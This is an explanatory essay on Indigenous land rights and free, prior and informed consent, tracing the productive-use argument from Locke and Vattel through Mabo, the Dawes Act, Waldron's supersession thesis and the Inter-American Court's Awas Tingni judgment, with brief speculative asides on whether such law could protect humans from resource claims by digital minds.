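# Indigenous land rights and free, prior and informed consent as protection against taking land for more productive use

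## The treaties, declarations and courts that protect Indigenous land

Indigenous land rights are the rights of Indigenous peoples to own, use and control the land they have traditionally lived on. Indigenous peoples are communities whose tie to a territory began before others colonised it or took control of it. They identify as distinct and usually do not dominate the state they now live in. In 2007 the United Nations put their number at 370 million. Many hold land as communal property under their own customs, often with no paper title from the state. Governments have long treated such land as empty or underused and given it to loggers, ranchers, mining companies, hotel builders and park authorities.

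The productive-use argument, a common justification for taking Indigenous land, is that the present holders should give way because others would produce more from the land or benefit more from it. Since 2001, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the Awas Tingni community against Nicaragua, human rights tribunals have repeatedly ruled against states that took or gave away Indigenous land. The law they apply is spread across two labour treaties, one UN declaration and a few short clauses in general human rights treaties that never mention Indigenous peoples.

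### Two labour conventions

The first treaty on the subject was *Convention (No. 107)* (1957) of the International Labour Organisation (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards. Its aim was for governments to bring about the "progressive integration" into national life of populations whose social and economic conditions were at "a less advanced stage" than those of the rest of the country. Governments could not use force to do this, and they had to let communities keep customs that did not conflict with the law or the integration programmes. Special protection was to last only as long as it was needed.

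The 1957 text protected land rights more strongly than its general outlook would suggest. Article 11 required states to recognise these populations' ownership, "collective or individual", of the lands they traditionally occupied. But Article 12 weakened this protection considerably by allowing governments to remove a population without its consent for reasons of national security, for the population's own health, or "in the interest of national economic development". The last of these grounds made more productive use of the land a lawful reason for removal, even though the treaty was meant to protect these populations.

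Indigenous Foundations' *ILO Convention 107*, a page on a University of British Columbia reference site, reports the critics' view that such clauses let states go on oppressing Indigenous peoples without consequence. That reading of the text is a little too strong, since Article 12 made removal an exceptional measure and entitled the displaced to land of at least equal quality and full compensation for any loss, though it gave them no way to refuse.

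In 1989 the ILO replaced the convention with a new one, Convention 169, whose preamble announces the purpose of removing the "assimilationist orientation" of the earlier standards. Three of its articles carry most of the weight on land:

- Article 13: governments must respect the special importance that a people's relationship with its land has for its culture and spiritual values. For the articles on resources and relocation, "lands" includes the whole environment of the areas that a people occupies or uses.
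- Article 14: governments must recognise ownership and possession of the lands a people traditionally occupies, and safeguard its use of shared lands where it has traditionally hunted, gathered or grazed animals. They must also identify these lands and set up procedures for deciding land claims.
- Article 15: peoples have a right to take part in using, managing and conserving the natural resources of their lands. Where the state owns the minerals, it must consult them before exploration or extraction, share the benefits where possible and pay for damage.

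Further articles cover consultation and relocation. States must consult in good faith to seek agreement, but they can meet this duty even if no agreement follows. Economic development is no longer a ground for removing people.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries*, a government register updated in June 2026, lists only 24 parties to the convention. Fifteen are in Latin America and the Caribbean, six are in Europe, and the other three are the Central African Republic, Nepal and Fiji. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States are not parties. Neither are Kenya and Suriname, which have both lost major cases over communal land, and this is one reason the tribunals in those cases had to look for protection in other treaties. India ratified the older Convention 107 in 1958 but never ratified the new one. Convention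 107, including its removal clause, remains in force for states in that position.

A state that has joined Convention 169 can withdraw only during one year in every ten, counted from the convention's entry into force on 5 September 1991, so the next window opens in September 2031. In August 2026 Chile's defence minister, Fernando Barros, called the treaty a "divisive factor" and said withdrawal was feasible, according to El Ciudadano's *Human Rights Expert Salvador Millaleo Critiques Defense Minister Barros* (2026). The interior minister contradicted him, and President José Antonio Kast said leaving was not a priority.

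### The UN Declaration

Far more states support the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which is not a treaty. Work on it began in 1982, and from 1995 Indigenous representatives took part in the drafting alongside governments. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007. The UN press release *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* gives the vote as 143 in favour and 4 against (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), with 11 abstentions.

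Australia, Canada and New Zealand objected mainly to the land and consent provisions of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is agreement that a community gives through its own procedures, without pressure, before a decision is made and with the relevant facts. The three states read the articles on consent as a veto over elected governments. New Zealand's representative said that Articles 26 and 28 might cover the whole country, including land that other citizens now lawfully owned. Canada feared that the land provisions would reopen matters already settled by treaty. The United States complained mostly about the process, saying that states had never had a chance to discuss the final text together.

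How far New Zealand's fear was justified depends on the wording of Article 26, which Department of Justice Canada's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020) reprints. The first paragraph of the article states a general right to lands that Indigenous peoples "have traditionally owned, occupied or otherwise used or acquired". The second gives them stronger rights to own, use, develop and control lands that they "possess" by reason of traditional ownership or use. The third requires states to recognize these lands legally, with due respect for the people's own customs and land tenure systems.

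Land that a people has already lost falls mainly under Article 28, which provides a right to redress for land taken without free, prior and informed consent. Redress can include restitution, the return of the land. Where return is not possible, the people is owed fair compensation, as land of equal quality, size and legal status, or as money or other redress. Article 26 is more modest than New Zealand's representative had suggested by running its first two paragraphs together, as if the right to own and control extended to everything a people had ever held. The first paragraph is vague enough, though, that the worry was understandable. Neither article explains whether return is "not possible" when somebody else now farms the land, so courts have had to decide.

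The first paragraph of Article 46 rules out any reading of the Declaration that would authorise the break-up of a state, a revision that helped to win over governments worried about self-determination. The second paragraph matters more for land. It requires any limit on the Declaration's rights to have a basis in law, respect international human rights obligations and not discriminate. The limit must also be "strictly necessary" either to secure the rights and freedoms of others or to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of a democratic society". A government could still try to present a mine or a dam as such a requirement, but it would have to prove much more than under the 1957 convention, which named national economic development as a sufficient reason.

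The Declaration has no ratifications and no court of its own, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Several governments that voted yes attached conditions. The United Kingdom said that it did not accept collective human rights in international law, apart from self-determination. Japan interpreted the land rights as subject to the interests of third parties and the public. Australia's representative went further and said that the text was not even evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound.

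All four opponents of the Declaration later changed position: Australia in 2009, New Zealand in April 2010, Canada that November, and the United States in December, as Global Issues' *U.S., Last Holdout on Native Rights Declaration, Reverses Stand* (2010) reported. The United States endorsed it cautiously. *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Background*, a page from the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a US federal agency, quotes the US position that the Declaration is "not legally binding or a statement of current international law" but has "both moral and political force".

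Although the Declaration is not binding, it has had legal effect in two ways. First, judges use it to interpret law that does bind the state. In October 2007, five weeks after the vote, the chief justice of Belize cited Article 26 in ruling for Maya villages on the basis of the Belizean constitution. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights later used the same article to interpret the property clause of its own treaty. Second, legislatures refer to the Declaration in statutes. Canada, which dropped its last reservations in 2016, passed an act in 2021 that commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the Declaration. Its 2019 statute on Indigenous child welfare had already recognised a right of self-government with reference to the Declaration. The Conversation's *Taking the Treaty out of child protection law* contrasts that statute with New Zealand's policy.

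Governments can drop their support again, and a declaration has no withdrawal clause to slow them down. In 2022 New Zealand's cabinet suspended its plan for implementing the Declaration, and in July 2024 the government confirmed that it had abandoned the work, according to *UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, a page from Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development. In April 2026 the Māori legal scholar Claire Charters and others told a UN forum that the government's positions amounted to rejecting the Declaration, as Te Ao Māori News reported in *NZ Govt Treaty clause overhaul draws criticism at UN forum* (2026). A US position paper of December 2025 dismissed a long list of UN resolutions, including those on Indigenous rights, as "performative" or "politicized", according to Acheson's *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights* (2026), a critical account from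 a disarmament advocacy group.

Most governments have not followed. A General Assembly committee approved the 2025 resolution on Indigenous rights by 160 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to *Third Committee of the General Assembly Took Up Resolution*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

### The property clauses, the culture clause and the bodies that apply them

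Most of the cases depend on three clauses in general human rights treaties. Article 21 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) protects everyone's "use and enjoyment" of their property. The law may subordinate that use to the interest of society, but the state may take property only for reasons of public utility or social interest, by lawful procedure and on payment of just compensation. Article 14 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) guarantees the right to property but allows lawful encroachment for public need or in the general interest of the community, and it does not mention compensation.

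The third is Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966), a UN treaty with no property clause. The article bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their own culture with the rest of their group. This right can apply to land use because some cultures consist largely of a way of using land, such as herding reindeer or fishing a particular lake.

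Different bodies apply these treaties, and their decisions differ in force.

| Body | Main clause for land | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | American Convention, Article 21 | Binding judgments |
| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | African Charter, Article 14 | Binding judgments |
| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | African Charter, Article 14 | Findings and recommendations |
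| UN Human Rights Committee | ICCPR, Article 27 | Findings, called "views", and recommendations |

A binding judgment legally requires a state to do what the court orders, which may mean marking out a boundary, paying money or handing land back, but no police force can make it comply. A finding from the Commission or the Committee is a reasoned conclusion by independent experts that a state has broken the treaty. A government can disagree with the finding, but the treaty itself still binds it.

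Communities have limited access to the bodies in the table. A community in the Americas must first petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which makes its own recommendations and may then refer the case to the Inter-American Court if the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The United States and Canada never ratified the American Convention, so the Commission can examine complaints against them but the Court cannot. In Africa, individuals may go directly to the African Court only if their state has made a special declaration allowing it, and few states have. Otherwise the African Commission can bring the case, as it did for the Ogiek of Kenya. The Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have joined an additional protocol to the Covenant.

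Convention 169 has no court of its own. An ILO committee of experts comments on how states apply it, and trade unions and employers' organisations can file formal complaints. An Indigenous community can file one only through these organisations.

### Proportionality review

Neither property clause is absolute, so a tribunal must decide which takings are permissible. Tribunals usually do this through proportionality review, in which they check whether a limit on a right is lawful, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and does not do more harm than good.

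Suppose a town wants a strip of a family's garden for a pavement, so that children can walk safely to school. The first check is whether any law lets the town take land for pavements. The aim, children's safety, is plainly legitimate. It is harder to show that taking the garden is necessary. If the town already owns a usable verge across the road, it does not need the garden, and the plan fails. If there is no other route, the last step is to weigh the family's loss against the benefit to the children. Taking a metre of lawn for a safe walk to school is probably acceptable, but taking the house to make the walk two minutes shorter is not, even if the town pays the full market price.

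The productive-use argument can enter this test twice. A government can cite economic growth as its legitimate aim, then cite it again in the final weighing, where the benefits to millions of citizens are set against the losses of a few hundred people. A judge who only added up gains and losses would nearly always find for the millions. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how strictly the tribunal examines alternatives and whether it treats some losses as too grave to be weighed against any gains. The most important of these is the loss of a community's ability to survive as a people, which means maintaining its social, cultural and economic life on its land.

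This body of law developed to protect small human communities from larger human societies, but humanity as a whole might one day be the smaller group. Digital minds (conscious or otherwise morally significant minds that may someday run on computers) could come to outnumber people many times over, and some might gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If digital minds claimed land and energy that humans hold, could the same rules protect the humans?

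## The argument that land should go to whoever uses it most productively

The productive-use argument is nearly three centuries older than most of the law that now limits it. European philosophers and lawyers developed it while their countries were settling the Americas, and they attached conditions that governments later tended to drop. The argument is serious with those conditions, but several of the problems that courts and critics have since pointed out were already present in the original texts.

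### Locke and the American acre

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke asked how, if God gave the earth to everybody in common, one person can come to own a piece of it without everybody else's consent. He answered that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. A man who picks an apple mixes his labour with it, and the apple becomes his. If he had first needed the consent of all mankind, Locke argued, he would have starved.

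The same rule applies to land, so a man owns as much as he can till and use the product of. Locke held that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils, and that a fenced field where the crop rots is open to anyone else. He also required the taker to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Locke thought that enclosing a field while land was plentiful was as harmless as taking a long drink from a river.

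He then tried to show that enclosure helps other people. A man who lives off ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has, in effect, given ninety acres to mankind, and Locke thought the true ratio was closer to a hundred to one. He also compared two acres of equal natural fertility, one in England and one in America. The English acre, sown with wheat, brought mankind a yearly benefit worth five pounds. The American acre brought perhaps less than a penny, or at any rate less than a thousandth as much. Locke concluded that labour accounts for nearly all the difference in value.

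If Locke had his facts right, settlers who enclosed land in America wronged nobody, because everyone else still had plenty and each farming family needed less land than a hunting family did. But the hunters were left with land "as good" only if the game stayed and the settlers stopped at ten acres.

Locke did not apply the rule to common land in England. Nobody could enclose a shared pasture there without the consent of all the other commoners, because the law had left it common, as the joint property of the parish. He limited this exception to countries with governments, money and commerce. But if a hunting nation's customs can also make its territory joint property, the same exception protects that territory, and settlers needed the nation's consent.

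### Vattel and the duty to cultivate

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *Law of Nations* (1758) became a standard handbook for diplomats and judges, based his argument on duty instead of labour. He held that nature obliges every nation to farm its land, because the earth cannot feed its inhabitants uncultivated. Hunting and herding were acceptable, he thought, when people were few. But once the population had grown, peoples who still lived that way held more land than they would need if they worked it, and they could not complain if more industrious nations that were "too closely confined" took part of it.

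Vattel limited this right in ways that later writers often left out. The newcomers could take only part of the land and had to stay within "just bounds". A nation could expand only to the extent that its own territory could not supply its basic needs. He called the Spanish conquest of Peru and Mexico a "notorious usurpation" because he considered them civilised empires. He wrote that the colonies in North America "might" be lawful because the people there had ranged through the land more than they had inhabited it.

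Combining Locke with Vattel gives the argument its best form:

1. The earth exists to support everyone, and nobody starts out with a better claim to a particular piece than anybody else.
2. Keeping others off a piece of land therefore needs a justification, which is that the holder uses it to support life.
3. Farming supports far more people per acre than hunting or herding.
4. Some people do not have enough land to live on, and no empty land is left for them.
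5. The present holders could live at least as well on part of what they have.
6. So the people without enough may take the rest.

Someone who accepts the first three premises can still reject the conclusion, because the fourth and fifth are claims about particular people in a particular place. If both are true, a refusal to share is hard to defend. The American jurist James Kent did not check them. In the passage that Teaching American History reprints from his *Commentaries on American Law*, he repeated Vattel's reasoning almost phrase for phrase but declared the French and English colonies "entirely lawful", leaving out Vattel's qualifications "might" and "just bounds".

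### Three versions of the argument

People who say that land should go to its most productive user may mean any of three things:

- The unowned-land version: land that nobody cultivates belongs to nobody, so taking it wrongs no one.
- The higher-output version: the holders do own the land, but they must give way to people who would produce more from it.
- The greater-welfare version: the holders own the land, but they must give way if others need it more or if total well-being would rise.

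Locke used all three versions without separating them. His claim that labour creates title belongs to the unowned-land version, his comparison of acres to the higher-output version, and his remark about giving ninety acres to mankind to the greater-welfare version. A change in land use can easily raise output without raising welfare. A tobacco plantation, for example, may earn far more than a hunting ground without feeding anyone who would otherwise go hungry. Vattel relied mostly on need, so his argument is the greater-welfare version. That version might one day count against humans if digital minds gained more from the same land and energy.

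### The unowned-land version in court

In 1823 the US Supreme Court could have adopted the unowned-land version of the argument. The plaintiffs claimed land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775, while William M'Intosh claimed it under a grant from the United States. M'Intosh's side drew on Locke to argue that the Indians had never owned the land in a way that let them sell it, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

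In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh but declined to decide whether farmers have a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters. He rested the government's title on discovery and conquest. Discovery gave one European state the sole right, against other European states, to acquire land from its inhabitants, and conquest gave a title that "the courts of the conqueror cannot deny". The Indians kept a right of occupancy, so they could stay on the land and use it as they chose, but they could sell it only to the government. This weakened their bargaining position, since they could not seek a better offer from another buyer.

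Marshall still used the productive-use argument as an excuse, if not a justification. Leaving the Indians in possession, he wrote, would "leave the country a wilderness". He also wrote that when farms came close, the game fled into thicker forest, the Indians followed it, and the government parcelled out the land behind them. Marshall had no wish to help the tribes, so his account is good evidence that settlement did not leave them with land "as good" as before.

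Australian courts went further than Marshall. They treated the continent as terra nullius, land belonging to no one, although people already lived there. In 1847 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the colony's waste lands had belonged to the Crown since 1788 because there was "no other proprietor". This remained the law until 1992. In 1982, five Meriam people from Murray Island, in the Torres Strait, sued for recognition of their land rights. Queensland replied that the land had become Crown property when it annexed the islands in 1879, as the Australian Dictionary of Biography recounts.

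In the leading judgment in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), Justice Gerard Brennan identified Vattel's argument about cultivation as one of the justifications Europeans had offered for treating inhabited land as terra nullius. He noted that the Meriam were "devoted gardeners", so the argument probably failed against them on its own terms. A ruling on that ground alone would have let the Meriam win but kept the old rule in force against mainland peoples who hunted and gathered. Brennan instead refused to rank peoples on a "scale of social organization" and overruled the earlier cases. He also applied the reasoning of 1847 in favour of Indigenous communities. If a community effectively keeps others off its land, it must own that land, because there is no other proprietor.

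The *Mabo* ruling ended the unowned-land version in Australian law but left much room for the other two. Brennan accepted that the state could extinguish native title if it showed a "clear and plain intention" to do so, and that courts could review the legality of such an act but not its merits. A Crown lease to the London Missionary Society had been enough to end the Meriam's title to one two-acre plot in the islands. Under the common law, a government could therefore still replace the holders with a more productive tenant, as long as it made its intention clear.

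### Allotment and the higher-output version

The United States applied the higher-output version of this argument on a very large scale. Reformers and settlers who wanted land both pushed to break up the reservations, and in 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act. The government divided reservations into individual plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, and offered the rest for sale as "surplus", according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. The policy relied on Vattel's idea that these peoples held more land than they needed, with Congress now deciding how much they needed.

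Tribes lost land through the sale of this surplus and of the plots themselves, which their holders could sell once a period of government trusteeship ended. By 1934 the government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act*. When officials judged that plots were not in productive use, they also forced many owners to lease them to outsiders, according to another entry, *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*.

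Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Other accounts put the remainder at 52 million, so the loss was between 86 and 90 million acres, a little under two-thirds of the total. Tribes have not regained land on a large scale and now control about 60 million acres in the lower 48 states.

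Congress also failed in its aim of turning Indians into farmers. Indian farming declined during the allotment period, according to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, an extract from a history of the subject. Most of the plots were poor farmland, and the government often spent ten dollars or less a year per person on equipment. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* notes that when an owner died, the heirs divided the plot until the pieces were too small to farm. A defender of the policy could argue that output may well have risen on the land that settlers bought, but the settlers received that gain, while the government often underpaid the tribes.

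### What the replies defeat, and what they leave standing

In most of these places the land was already in use. Hunters need large territories because game moves, and herders need them because grass runs out. Locke's comparison of acres leaves this out, because he valued an American acre by what its yield would sell for in England. By that method, a burial ground and the knowledge of where deer spend the winter are worth nothing. In *Before Mine!* (2023), Angela Riley, a law professor and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, adds that land in Indigenous property systems can be sacred and impossible to replace with other land or money. She also argues that the colonisers ignored virtually every theory of property that would have favoured the people already there, including the rule of first come, first served.

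This reply defeats the version of the argument that treats the land as unowned. It is less effective against the version based on higher output, because an acre of wheat feeds more people than an acre of forest, even if the true gap is much smaller than a thousand to one.

A better objection to the higher-output version is that nobody applies it consistently. Vattel called Spain the most fertile and worst cultivated country in Europe. He blamed the Church for owning too much land and royal contractors for discouraging the peasants. He recommended reform, and did not suggest that France, with its better farmers, could take part of Spain. Ordinary farmers also do not lose a field because a neighbour would grow more on it. Ownership would be worth very little if it lasted only until a more efficient user appeared. The Inter-American Court later took a similar view when Paraguay defended its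 refusal to return land on the ground that the present owners farmed it productively.

Who gets the extra output also matters. If the newcomers would gain much more than the holders would lose, they can afford to rent or buy the land at a price the holders accept. A defender of taking the land has to explain why this would not work. Sometimes it wouldn't, because one family can block a railway by refusing to sell, or because the people who need the land are destitute and cannot pay. The appeal to destitution belongs to the greater-welfare version of the argument, and it applied to few colonial ventures. Locke's examples of improved land included acres of tobacco and sugar, which nobody needs to survive.

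The greater-welfare version of the argument survives these replies, but only in a much narrower form. Most people accept that a starving traveller may take food from a full barn, and most legal systems let the state buy land compulsorily for a road or a hospital. But an argument from need cannot justify taking land for people who already have enough. It also supports taking first from whoever has the most to spare, and that has rarely been an Indigenous community.

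### Waldron's supersession thesis

The most influential modern argument against returning Indigenous land is a form of the greater-welfare version. In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, accepted that the original takings were wrong but argued that an unjust act can lead to a just situation if circumstances change enough. The injustice then "has been superseded".

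Waldron later illustrated this with a story about two groups in a dry region. Each owns a waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone. One group unjustly starts using the other's waterhole without offering its own in return. Then a natural disaster dries up every waterhole except the one that was intruded on. The intruders have nowhere else to drink, so Waldron concludes that they are now entitled to share it and that turning them away would be a new wrong, even though the original one has not been repaired.

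He thought that the same could happen with land, mostly because of changes in population and need. This applies Locke's "enough, and as good" condition to the original holders. A people may fairly keep a huge territory while there is plenty for everyone, but its claim weakens once millions of others have been born and need somewhere to live. Caleb Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, notes that Waldron applied the thesis to land that settlers took in North America, Australia and New Zealand, with most attention to the Māori.

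*Against Supersession* (2015), a critical reply to Waldron, separates three strands in his reasoning. The first is that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice, or therefore what would put the victims in the position they would have been in. The second is that entitlements fade, because people build their lives around what they control, and after generations without the land the victims' descendants no longer build their lives around it. The third is the argument from changed circumstances.

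The fading argument looks the weakest of the three. The connection often faded because the taker kept the land, and it is odd to let a wrong weaken the claim to have it put right. For some communities the connection has not faded. Australian law has nonetheless adopted something close to this argument. In *Mabo*, Brennan held that native title disappears once "the tide of history" has washed away a group's observance of its traditional laws and customs.

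The argument from changed circumstances is much harder to dismiss, but it is easy to exaggerate how much it justifies. In the waterhole story, the intruders would be entitled to drink after the disaster even if they had never intruded before, because their entitlement depends on present need and not on the passage of time. So the thesis does not support the claim of a current owner who is not in need, such as a company that could easily sell its cattle ranch. Even the thirsty group gets only a share of the waterhole for as long as the emergency lasts, not ownership. Waldron has since accepted that supersession comes in degrees.

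Paul Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has established only that unjust distributions can become just in limited circumstances, and that it is not clear that colonisation in Australia meets the conditions. Waldron had said in 1992 that supersession does not always happen. To use Waldron's thesis against a particular claim, a government would have to show that returning that land would leave other people without a fair share, which would be difficult for thinly populated public land.

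Harrison grants that changed circumstances can override a claim to get the land back, but he thinks a claim to reparation for the wrong survives them. Waldron has since agreed that such changes do not cancel compensation for the original injustice. On this view, a state could sometimes lawfully keep the land and still owe a large amount of compensation for having taken it.

The thesis also gives governments a reason to delay returning stolen land, since holding it for long enough would make their possession just. Waldron replied that the thesis may still be true, and that nobody should pretend otherwise to discourage injustice. That is a fair answer for a philosopher, but a court has to set rules that governments will anticipate. It could reasonably refuse to count any change of circumstances that the state itself caused, for example by settling people on disputed land while a claim was pending.

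Waldron cautions that everything depends on which circumstances people take to be morally significant. In *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, the Inuvialuit legal scholar Gordon Christie objects that settler societies make this choice by their own standards and leave out Indigenous law and morality. Need could still outweigh an old title in principle, but Christie's objection means that a state's own courts are badly placed to decide when it does. They would be judging the basis of their own government's title, and Marshall admitted to being in that position when he said that he could not question a conquest.

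## How long possession becomes legal property: Awas Tingni v Nicaragua

Awas Tingni is an Indigenous Mayagna, or Sumo, community of more than 600 people in the north of Nicaragua's Atlantic region. Its members farm, gather fruit and medicinal plants, hunt and fish across a large area of forest that they hold in common. In the 1990s they had no state title to any of it. The government treated much of the forest as its own and licensed a company to log it. In *Awas Tingni Community v. Nicaragua* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had to decide whether a community without state title to its land could have property rights that a state must respect.

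### The logging concession and the failed petitions

The community accepted some logging. In 1992 it signed a forest management contract with the timber company MADENSA. Two years later the community, MADENSA and the environment ministry signed another agreement, in which the ministry promised to help define the communal lands and to do nothing that would undermine the community's claim. But in January 1995 the ministry's forestry service approved a logging plan from a different company, SOLCARSA, and in March 1996 the ministry granted SOLCARSA a thirty-year concession over about 62,000 hectares.

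Awas Tingni's main remedy in Nicaragua was amparo, a petition asking a court to stop officials from violating constitutional rights. The community's case looked promising because the constitution recognised the communal lands of the Atlantic coast. But filing was difficult because the nearest court with jurisdiction was in Matagalpa, and a Miskito lawyer, Lottie Cunningham, testified that the journey took three days.

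| Filed | By whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | The community | The appeal court rejected it within days as too late, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 1997 |
| March 1996 | Two members of the regional council | The Supreme Court struck down the concession in February 1997, because the council's board had approved it without a vote of the full council |
| November 1997 | The community | The Supreme Court rejected it in October 1998 as too late |

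In the first rejection, the appeal court held that the community had tacitly consented to the concession by waiting more than thirty days after learning of the plans, although the ministry did not sign the contract for another six months. The Supreme Court then took more than seventeen months to decide an appeal for which the law allowed 45 days.

Even the successful petition achieved little at first. The regional council ratified the concession in October 1997, and the minister cancelled it only in February 1998, after the Supreme Court reported him to the president for disobeying its ruling. None of these decisions dealt with who owned the land. Before the cancellation, the community had complained to the Inter-American Commission, which took the case to the Inter-American Court in June 1998.

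### A titling law for productive farmers

Nicaragua replied that the community had used the wrong procedure. It said the community should have applied to the land reform institute for a title under a 1986 law, but never had.

The 1986 law did not suit a hunting territory well. It guaranteed land to people who worked it "productively and efficiently", and it let the state redistribute land that was abandoned, uncultivated or badly farmed. One article promised that the state would provide the peoples of the Atlantic coast with the "necessary lands", but it did not recognise land they already owned. In effect, people generally had to use land productively to hold it, while Indigenous communities' entitlement depended on need.

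The Court concluded that Nicaragua had no effective procedure for marking out and titling communal land. The state had issued no titles to Indigenous communities since 1990, and several witnesses said that nobody knew where to apply. The most damaging evidence came from the government's own witness, Marco Antonio Centeno, the head of the rural titling office, who testified that his office could not properly issue Indigenous titles before a new law was in place. The office would therefore have refused the community's application, so the community can hardly be blamed if it did not apply. Centeno also conceded that the record included a copy of a register entry, of uncertain date, in which two representatives of the community requested 16,000 hectares.

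### Six hundred people and 150,000 hectares

Nicaragua also argued that Awas Tingni had split off from an older community, that nobody had proved its presence on the land before 1945, and that other Indigenous communities had titles or older claims to parts of the area. The Commission answered that most of the inhabitants had arrived in the 1940s, but from Tuburús, an earlier settlement inside the same ancestral territory.

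Nicaragua also argued that about 600 people were "irrationally" claiming roughly 150,000 hectares, more than they needed for subsistence. That is 250 hectares per person, and the whole area is nearly as large as Greater London. Centeno testified that under a treaty with Britain, which Nicaragua carried out early in the twentieth century, a coastal household of four was due eight manzanas, or about 1.4 hectares per person. At that rate, Awas Tingni would have received about 840 hectares, well under one per cent of its claim.

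Nicaragua was arguing that a community may own only as much land as its members need to live on. It was not arguing that loggers would make better use of the forest, although a logging concession had prompted the case. A rule based on need limits what a small group can own even if nobody else has a use for the rest. A rule based on productivity could take land that the community badly needs if a plantation there would produce more, but it would leave the community with all 150,000 hectares if no other use would be more productive than hunting. Nicaragua's position was closer to Vattel's complaint that hunting peoples held more land than they would need if they farmed it.

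If the community owned the forest, Nicaragua could take it only on the conditions in Article 21 of the American Convention, including compensation. Nicaragua used the headcount to deny that the community had ever owned the extra land. If that argument had succeeded, those conditions would not have applied, and the state could have leased the land as its own to anyone for productive use, without meeting any test.

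The figure of 250 hectares per member is also less informative than it looks, because it divides the territory into private shares when hunters range over the same ground and neighbouring communities use parts of it too. In the defences that the Court recorded, Nicaragua gave no estimate of how much land the members needed. A researcher who had coordinated a study of 128 coastal communities testified that the claim was of middling size among those he had mapped. But he was comparing Awas Tingni with blocks of several communities, so the claim may have been ordinary in total area and still unusually large per person.

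Nicaragua had a stronger objection to the changing size of the claim. The register entry mentioned 16,000 hectares, a later map showed more than 50,000, and the state's mapping institute measured about 156,000. Nicaragua called this change bad faith. It might equally reflect the lack of an official survey, but it was a good reason not to accept the community's figure without one.

### From possession to ownership

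The Court did not answer the argument about size directly. It first asked whether the community owned land at all, and reasoned in roughly these steps:

1. The words of a human rights treaty have a meaning of their own, and judges interpret them in the light of present conditions. A state therefore cannot decide what "property" means by pointing to its own land law.
2. The drafters of Article 21 considered the phrase "private property" and replaced it with "his property", so the text does not cover individual ownership only.
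3. Article 29 forbids any reading of the Convention that restricts a right which national law already recognises, and Nicaragua's constitution recognised communal ownership.
4. Article 21 therefore protects land that a community holds in common.
5. Indigenous customary law must count in deciding who holds such land. Given these customs, possession "should suffice" for a community without a title to obtain official recognition and registration of its property.

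The last step is the most important, and the Court covered it in only two sentences. It means that when the state issues a title, it records ownership that the community already has. Roque Roldán, a Colombian lawyer, testified as an expert that Colombian law already worked this way and treated the title deed as a form of evidence. In 2006, in a case against Paraguay, the Court stated the rule more fully, holding that traditional possession has the same effects as a full title granted by the state.

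This differs from adverse possession, the rule in many legal systems that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough becomes its owner. Nicaragua argued that adverse possession could not help Awas Tingni because its hold on the land was "precarious", meaning that it occupied the land but not as an owner. The Court did not need to settle this, because adverse possession takes land from an earlier owner, and the Court did not accept that the state had become the owner simply because nobody else had papers. Brennan had reasoned similarly in *Mabo*.

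How far the ruling depended on Nicaraguan law is debatable. The Court cited Article 5 of the constitution when it declared that the community owned the lands it inhabited. It also noted that Nicaragua had not objected to declaring the community an owner, only to the extent of the land. Another government could therefore have argued that the Court had merely held Nicaragua to its own constitution.

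The Court then found that Nicaragua had violated Article 21 in two ways. It had failed to mark out the community's land, so members did not know how far they could freely use it, and it had granted concessions in an area that "could correspond, fully or in part" to that land. The word "could" helps communities because it meant that Awas Tingni did not have to prove it owned each hectare of the concession. The state had caused the uncertainty by never surveying the territory and could not benefit from it.

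### What the Court ordered and what it left open

The Court ordered Nicaragua to create an effective procedure for titling Indigenous land across the country. Within fifteen months Nicaragua also had to delimit, demarcate and title the Awas Tingni territory, with the community's full participation and in accordance with its customs. Until then the state could not do anything that would affect the value or use of the land where the community lived, or let others do so. Nicaragua also had to spend $50,000 on works for the community's benefit, about $83 a member, and pay $30,000 in costs. The Court awarded nothing for material damage because the Commission had not proved any.

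The vote on the violations was seven to one. The dissenter, Alejandro Montiel Argüello, whom Nicaragua had appointed for the case, thought that a titling procedure existed and that the lack of new titles showed only that the communities were not interested in them. Centeno's testimony makes that hard to believe. But Montiel Argüello voted for the orders to create a titling procedure and title the community's land.

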